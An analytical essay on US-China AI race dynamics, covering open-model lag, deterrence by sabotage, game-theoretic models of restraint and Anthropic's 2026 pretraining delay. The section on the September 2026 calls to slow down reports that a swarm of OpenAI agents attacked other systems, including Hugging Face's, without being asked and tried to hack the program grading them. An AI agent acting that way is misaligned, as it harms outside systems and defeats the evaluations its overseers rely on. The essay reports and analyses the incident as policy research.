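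These figures differ partly because they cover different skills. The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests probably better show how a model handles unfamiliar work.

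Rankings can also make a follower look closer than it is. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A model can outscore most of its closed rivals and still be months behind, because the lag depends on when a closed model first reached the same score.

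Some gaps are deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. This can't explain Epoch AI's October figure, which was for a different model, but it could make future cyber gaps look larger than the real difference in the developers' skill.

None of these measurements shows how far the leading company is ahead of its nearest rival, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed. The measurements also exclude models that companies use only internally, which matter most for automated research. The true gap between an American leader and a Chinese follower could be larger or smaller than measured, depending on what each has held back.

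The trend is unclear too. Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four the following spring. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The six-month lag in *AI 2027* for mid-2026 was a reasonable guess.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the best models started improving twice as fast, a follower still four months behind would be about 16 points behind.

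### Whether the acceleration has begun

The strongest claim that AI progress has accelerated is Amodei's statement in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. As head of Anthropic, Amodei can see unreleased models and how much of the company's research they do. But he made the statement while arguing for limits on the speed of AI development, and the case for those limits is much stronger if he is right.

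In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he evidently thinks AI doesn't yet do all the work of improving AI.

Heavy use of AI in research doesn't prove that progress is faster. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a lot and only keep progress at its old rate. A run of better models could also come from more computing power.

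It is also unclear how much faster "drastically faster" is. At the old speed, the three-month gap that Raschka measured for Kimi represents about three months of progress. If research is twice as fast, the same gap represents about six months of progress at the old speed, and if it is ten times as fast, about 30 months. Amodei's statement is good evidence that AI now contributes substantially to AI research, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish which of these figures is closest.

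A few more months of benchmark scores may not be enough to show how far the acceleration will go. Ord shows that we can't tell from growth over a limited period whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, since slow growth can precede much faster growth. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each generation of training takes. A steep fall in that time would be an early warning that a lead of a few months was about to become much more valuable.

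## State involvement and the belief in a decisive advantage

The other half of the late-peak view is that states join the race in earnest once superintelligence seems close, and that they fear losing it more than any company would. A company that loses a race loses sales, and its investors can put their money elsewhere, but a government that expects a rival to dominate it has no such way out.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why states might fear a rival's superintelligence more than its transformative AI. If transformative AI spread gradually, like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, other countries could adopt it and keep rough military parity. A country might also gain more from using AGI widely than from building it first. A decisive military advantage requires a leap in capability, most plausibly to superintelligence, that comes too suddenly for rivals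 to respond and defeats their nuclear deterrent.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. Even nuclear weapons wouldn't be a reliable defense for a country two years behind. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of only months might be decisive.

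In 2024, Aschenbrenner didn't think governments had grasped this yet. He expected Washington and Beijing to do so as AI began to automate software engineering and companies approached valuations of $10 trillion. He thought China would then have a clear path to catching up, by stealing American algorithms and building data centres and power stations faster than the United States could. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

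Aschenbrenner most fears a tight race through the intelligence explosion. Neither side would have time for safety, and new weapons would keep upsetting the military balance. Each side would have only a short time to disable the other's computing clusters before the gap between them became permanent. He thinks the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially.

He also thinks a treaty would be least likely to hold at this point. The arms control agreements of the 1980s could survive some cheating because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more wouldn't have changed much. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement could win outright.

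Aschenbrenner's remedy is an American lead of about two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But the plan requires China not to attack during the two years it is losing, and Aschenbrenner himself wants to offer the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also question his assumption that the United States would spend its lead on safety.

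### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same two assumptions that the case for racing needs. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first danger is war. If China knows that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the system is finished. A cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might be more tempting than a nuclear one because it might seem containable. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

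They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to fear that China was racing. The United States might hide its project, but that would be hard with one so large because other countries can observe its construction, energy use and supply chains. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Similarly, if Chinese spies can copy the American work, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

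The second danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive also leaves little time to adapt methods of control, and a race diverts effort from that work. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing make loss of control more likely and worse, but they take no position on how likely it is overall.

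The third danger is concentrated power at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. A race would also require speed and secrecy, which leave little room for democratic oversight. The United States could therefore lose its democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

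Rendall and colleagues also list three risks. They share the fears of war and loss of control, but their third risk is that the United States might lose the race. On war, they add that uncertainty about each other's AI could lead both sides into a conflict that each expects to win, and that a race could encourage states to hand nuclear decisions to AI. On loss of control, they point out that even careful governments will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious competitor may decide the outcome for everyone.

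These dangers don't guarantee restraint. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that threatens human survival. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They go ahead because the first risk is smaller. They would accept any risk up to 20 percent, but if they thought China had only a 5 percent chance of building superintelligence, they would refuse a 10 percent risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, these leaders have an enmity of 1, an attitude that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

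Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think cooperation is possible, because they see the race as a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustration uses payoffs like these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
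| State races | 2 | 1 |

If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $10p$ and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$. Holding back is better if $p$ is above one ninth, or only about 11 percent.

The result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival won't race before it will hold back too. If it is worth 11, the state races even when it is certain that its rival won't, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can set this payoff low because they think anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should also believe in its dangers. But a leader could easily believe in the advantage and dismiss the dangers.

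### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack could prevent a race. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project because they fear being dominated or fear that the state will lose control of its AI. Each state expects this response, so none makes the attempt.

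*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this partly as a forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be inclined to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could turn this into stable deterrence. One proposed measure is to build data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

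*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. It agrees that threats of sabotage may become the default between rival AI powers. States could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or chip supply chains. But China could answer with a nuclear strike on the United States, which none of the targeted countries could have done when the main attacks took place.

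If MAIM worked, it would weaken the case for a late peak, because states would gain least from racing when superintelligence was close. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that it would. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state may not be able to tell how far a rival's project has got, or who sabotaged its own. The damage may also be temporary, since the victim can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

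They also doubt that states would carry out the threat. Most people see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone writing as a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a clearer red line, which is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expects such an effort to take months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt, and argues that before that point, a short lead isn't worth enough to justify an attack.

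This reply makes MAIM more plausible, but it assumes that spies can tell automated research from the ordinary use of AI in research, which already happens at every leading company. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it is harder for rivals to observe each other than the proposal acknowledges. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* stresses that there must also be some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

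Deterrence may also become less stable as AI advances. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could improve surveillance and cyber defence until covert sabotage no longer works. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous. A state can't easily avoid this problem, because the defences that protect its AI from thieves and terrorists also protect it from a rival's sabotage.

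A credible threat of sabotage could make the late stage more intense if the sabotage might fail. A leader that expects an attack has reason to hide its project and get through the months when it is vulnerable as fast as possible. Safety work that prolongs those months would make the leader less secure as well as delay it.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

All these arguments stem from the fear that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that "AGI" would do this, and he uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

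Fearon argues that until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a large population and economy usually won. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads and still hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even if it is weaker.

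To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict random movements without more information.

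A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and an enemy could avoid it by smuggling nuclear bombs into the country beforehand. Fearon observes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past determined governments. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of the weapons, but thinks a world with such AI would have worse problems.

Fearon and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how quickly ideas become working weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing interceptors and drones within a few years. Fearon expects engineering, production and training to take long enough for other states to respond, even without the most advanced AI. The defender also has the easier task, because it only has to keep a reasonable chance that a few bombs will get through, not match the leader's technology. Fearon's argument is therefore strong against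 a lead of a few months, but weaker against one worth decades of progress, because nobody knows what a defender would then face.

Rendall and colleagues press this last point, suggesting that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything we can imagine, no sensible policy is possible and racing to build it makes little sense. In his view, nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He thus reaches Katzke and Futerman's third danger from the opposite direction. If superintelligence is less powerful than Aschenbrenner thinks, a state has less reason to race for it, and if it is as powerful as he thinks, winning the race is also dangerous.

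However, nuclear weapons protect a country against conquest but not against every kind of loss. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory or disable an opponent's conventional forces, and could make one economy much larger than another. A government might consider permanent second place a grave loss even if nobody could invade the country. If Fearon is right, enmity could still be substantial, but governments would have less reason to equate a rival's victory with extinction.

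### What leaders believe and what is true

Even if Fearon is right, the race may be no calmer. Karl Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a government that fears a disarming strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is unrealistic. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel the same.

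Mueller is writing about attacks, but beliefs affect safety in the same way. Suppose leaders would have an enmity of 0.3 if a rival's superintelligence meant only a large economic setback, and of 1 if it meant domination. If they put the chance of domination at $b$, their expected enmity is $0.3 + 0.7b$. With a lead of 0.3, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| Believed chance of domination | Expected enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
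|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 54% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.35 | 65% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but none of them depends on whether superintelligence would really bring domination. That question matters only after somebody has built it safely. If leaders put the chance of domination at 80 percent and Fearon is right, they run a 65 percent risk of disaster for a military advantage that doesn't exist. If they put it at 10 percent and Aschenbrenner is right, they race fairly carefully, but the winner can dominate the loser.

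The enmity in the formula is the leader's estimate of the follower's enmity. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of domination at 10 percent, but American leaders, who are ahead, assume that the Chinese put it at 80 percent. The United States would then choose a safety level of 0.35, less than half the 0.81 it could have chosen while still winning.

Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for it militarily, at least if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little control over such claims, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

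### Late recognition

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete evidence of it. This disbelief would make them slow to see the danger of losing control, but it would also make a preventive war less likely. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like a harmless research project. Either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

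Race intensity would peak later if governments were slow to recognize that AI could give a decisive advantage. A government that puts the chance of domination at 10 percent when transformative AI arrives might put it at 80 percent after watching AI make years of progress in months. In the example above, the chance of disaster then rises from 19 to 65 percent even though the lead, the technology and the cost of safety stay the same. Companies see their own models first, so they could feel the pressure much earlier than governments.

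The delay could also be too long for governments to affect the race. If the intelligence explosion takes 12 months and governments need 9 to recognise it, they have 3 months to race, negotiate or attack. If they need 15, superintelligence arrives before they react, and the most intense competition will have been between companies. A slower explosion makes a state-driven peak more likely because it gives governments more time to become alarmed and respond.

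Rival governments may not recognise the prospect of a decisive advantage at the same time. The leader's government may recognise it first because it has the best access to the leading companies. Until the follower does too, the leader can be careful, since nobody is trying hard to overtake it. But the leader might instead hurry to finish before the follower notices, especially if it fears sabotage.

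### What American and Chinese officials say

The United States had official advocates of a race well before clear evidence of superintelligence. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman thought the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

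The Trump administration has since adopted this language. It called its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race* and said it sought "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so.

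That slogan implies a finish line, but the prize could be markets, military power or prestige, so it isn't good evidence that Trump expects superintelligence to disarm China. Rendall and colleagues also find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. If so, American leaders may believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage without believing that it could escape their control, a combination that turns Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

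American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected to lose its independence if China built superintelligence first would be very unlikely to allow those sales. Rendall and colleagues also see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI development.

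They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence mainly because of what officials say and do in public, which can't rule out a secret programme. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is more dismissive and attributes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to beat China. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

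China may have sound reasons not to race. Mueller suggests in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that China could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and try to use them better. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. In that case, they would have less to fear from coming second and would gain more from spying on American projects than from sabotaging them.

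That could change if Chinese leaders became convinced that the United States was racing to dominate them. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account takes hold, even if that account is wrong today. American officials would then take the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right to hurry.

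## Why competition might ease before superintelligence

Competitors might slow down as superintelligence approaches if it becomes obvious that whoever builds it could lose control of it, which would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. People who expect a late peak instead think competitors will race hardest at this stage, because of what they stand to lose if a rival builds superintelligence first.

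Fear of a shared disaster can stop a race only if it is strong enough to change each competitor's best choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take enormous risks even though a disaster would leave them all with nothing.

### How a shared disaster changes the game

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace such a change in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assign to two states, then revise them in three steps. Each row of the table keeps the revisions above it:

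| Assumption | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The last row is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, since a state does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0) but by holding back if its rival holds back (5 rather than 3).

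This change comes from the lower payoff for racing alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify mainly by doubting that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The added danger in the second row lowers the payoff when both states race, but it doesn't cause the change, because each state still does better by racing. Yet a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so the danger should lower the payoff for racing alone too.

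In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one chooses the faster pace, the other is first with probability $x$, which is less than one half. If either chooses the faster pace, both suffer an expected loss $c$, whoever is first.

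Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to $1-x$, and being first is worth $A-B$ more than being second. Racing is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

If $c$ is larger than this gain, racing is the better choice for a country only if its rival races. The country then suffers from the rival's haste whether or not it races too, so it may as well improve its own chance of winning.

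### Finding the threshold

Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating a rival that races. Racing then gains a country 0.3 × 60 = 18. Suppose also that a disaster would cost each country 90. The expected cost of racing equals the gain when the chance of disaster is 18/90, or 20 percent. The table shows a country's expected payoffs on either side of that threshold:

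| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 70 | 43 |
| 10% | Race | 79 | 61 |
| 30% | Hold back | 70 | 25 |
| 30% | Race | 61 | 43 |

At 10 percent, a country does better by racing whether its rival races or holds back, but at 30 percent it does better by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same.

The country has to be fairly confident that its rival will hold back, though. If the chance of disaster is 30 percent, holding back gains 9 if the rival also holds back and loses 18 if the rival races, so the country must be at least two thirds confident in the rival's restraint. In general, the confidence it needs is the threshold divided by the chance of disaster, so at 40 percent it needs to be only half confident. Both requirements are stricter than in Katzke and Futerman's example, where about 11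 percent confidence was enough.

The cost $c$ covers only the danger that racing adds. If superintelligence would be just as dangerous when built slowly, a country that held back would fall behind without becoming any safer. Abraham and colleagues also assume that somebody will certainly build AGI, so the countries in their model can't avoid the danger by never building it. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether extra time makes AI safer.

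Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing undermines safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, developers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Racing also makes some safety research less useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't help much if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

The model probably understates the case for restraint against a rival that is already racing, because it assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two. In the example, if the second country to race added more than 20 percentage points to the chance of disaster, it would do better to hold back even though its rival was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state certain that its rival will race should race too, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination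 by a rival.

### Why a higher risk may not be enough

As superintelligence approaches, the prize may grow along with the danger. Suppose second place is worth 40 early in the race but nothing later, because the winner could dominate the loser. A country's gain from racing then rises from 18 to 30, and the threshold from 20 to 33 percent. If the perceived chance of disaster also doubles from 15 to 30 percent, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does. Competition eases only if fear of disaster grows faster than the gain from coming first.

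For competition to ease, leaders in both countries also have to fear disaster. Suppose the early payoffs still apply, and American leaders put the chance of disaster at 30 percent while Chinese leaders put it at 10 percent. China races whatever the United States does, and if the United States knows this, it races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risk in the same way, and they acknowledge this as a limitation of the model.

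Evidence could bring those estimates together, but only if rival governments trust it. Chinese officials might see American warnings about losing control of AI as an attempt to slow China down, and American officials might see Chinese warnings the same way.

### How nearness and repetition affect restraint

Countries can change their pace over time. In a second version of the RAND model, they invest in rounds, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns something from its existing AI. Suppose each earns 4 per round if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it earns 6 and the other earns 1.

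At a 30 percent chance of disaster, racing against a careful rival lowers a country's payoff by 9 when AGI arrives but raises it by 2 in every round before that. Holding back is the better choice if AGI is, on average, fewer than four and a half rounds away. A country that raced for revenue when AGI was distant would therefore have reason to hold back once AGI was close.

At a 10 percent chance of disaster, the result is the opposite. Each country gains by racing both before AGI arrives and when it does, so only the threat of retaliation can prevent a race. Suppose each country promises to hold back until the other races, and then to race permanently. This threat works if AGI is nine rounds away on average, because a country that broke the agreement would lose many rounds of peaceful revenue, but it fails if AGI is only one round away.

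The approach of superintelligence could calm the race or end any existing restraint, depending on how dangerous governments think racing is. The model can't represent a single race from start to finish, because it holds the chance of AGI arriving in each round fixed. It also assumes that a country can see when its rival starts to race, though discovering this may take months in practice.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single contest between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side chooses to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root adds accumulating dangers,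 such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. These dangers could create conditions for a nonproliferation agreement.

A risk that seems tolerable for one year can become intolerable over several. If each year of racing carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, five years would carry about 23 percent, which is above the threshold in the earlier example. But only future danger gives a government a reason to stop. With one year left, stopping avoids only a 5 percent risk, however many years have already passed safely. Accumulating risk is therefore a stronger reason for an agreement early in the race than at the end, unless each year is much more dangerous than the last.

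### A lead beyond reach, mergers and verification

Pressure could also fall without any change in how people see the danger if one competitor got so far ahead that the others gave up, as followers do in some patent races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this is likely. They suggest that a state might need to be about 15 levels of capability ahead to dominate its rivals, rather than one, and theft or sabotage could keep the gap from growing that large. If an intelligence explosion did open such a gap, it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

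Mergers would reduce the number of competitors, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. A merged American project could pool its chips and stop worrying about domestic rivals. But it would concentrate power, and it would still have Chinese rivals, which might see the merger as the start of a national push for dominance. Amodei warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so companies may need the government's help even to coordinate without merging. A joint project between the United States and China would end the contest between them, but governments that trusted each other enough to share a project could probably settle for a simpler agreement.

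Better verification seems the most promising of these routes, because it makes a state more confident that its rival is holding back. With the payoffs in the worked example, a state that is 50 percent confident of this will hold back only if it puts the chance of disaster above 40 percent. If inspections raise its confidence to 80 percent, that threshold falls to 25 percent, so verification can ease competition even if nobody becomes more afraid of AI.

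Inspectors could start with the large computing clusters that advanced AI needs, which are relatively easy to monitor. But more efficient algorithms may eventually let developers do the same work with less equipment, and inspections could reveal secrets that help a rival catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that violations must also be punished, and that if small violations could bring a decisive advantage, even those would need severe punishment. They find few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond economic sanctions.

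Verification also takes time to negotiate and build. Governments that wait until the danger is obvious may have a reason to cooperate but no way to check whether others are cooperating.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The autumn of 2026 is an early test of whether visible danger eases competition. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these systems, and their task didn't require it. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

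Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. According to the argument that competition might ease, such a warning works because one company's accident changes what its rivals believe about their own systems.

Amodei proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. His plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part whatever its rivals did.

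The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours that AI development should slow down. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official who explains the episode there, thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

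Investors make a slowdown harder. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the calls for a slowdown. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay the company's offering. Delaying an offering costs more than endorsing an essay, though it isn't the same as delaying research.

### Anthropic's delay

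On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The company had decided it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead.

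Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, which it calls an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't keep risks low, so these steps went further than its policy seemed to require.

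The delay may do little to postpone the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

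Waiting before using a new model for research would have a larger effect, because the wait recurs with each new model. Lifland's median estimates for two waiting periods are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

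These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require the longer period, and the estimate for it assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

If Lifland is right, the six-week delay is also weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears, because losing only two or three days of progress towards its most powerful systems doesn't reduce a company's research lead much. The company could still lose customers if its next product arrives six weeks late. The delay is therefore better evidence of how much revenue Anthropic will risk than of how far it would let a rival get ahead in automating research.

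### Why a domestic slowdown may not be enough

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright.

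Lifland disagrees because making the risk very small would probably take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On those figures, the United States couldn't spend two years on safety and stay ahead unless China slowed down too.

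One answer is to slow China by other means, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while seeking an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this and agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Controls could lengthen the lead, but they may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China would have to trust that the country restricting its access to chips would not use a shared slowdown to secure its own dominance.

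Lifland instead proposes that the United States first pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which *AI 2040: Plan A* is one model. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, which is to resume development as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

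The initial pause would be more believable than a promise to be careful, because the United States would give up part of its lead. That matters in the RAND model, where restraint depends on how confident each country is about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, because the rival has less reason to fear domination. But a pause can't replace verification, because China could welcome it in public and secretly use the time to catch up. The United States would then resume the race with a smaller lead.

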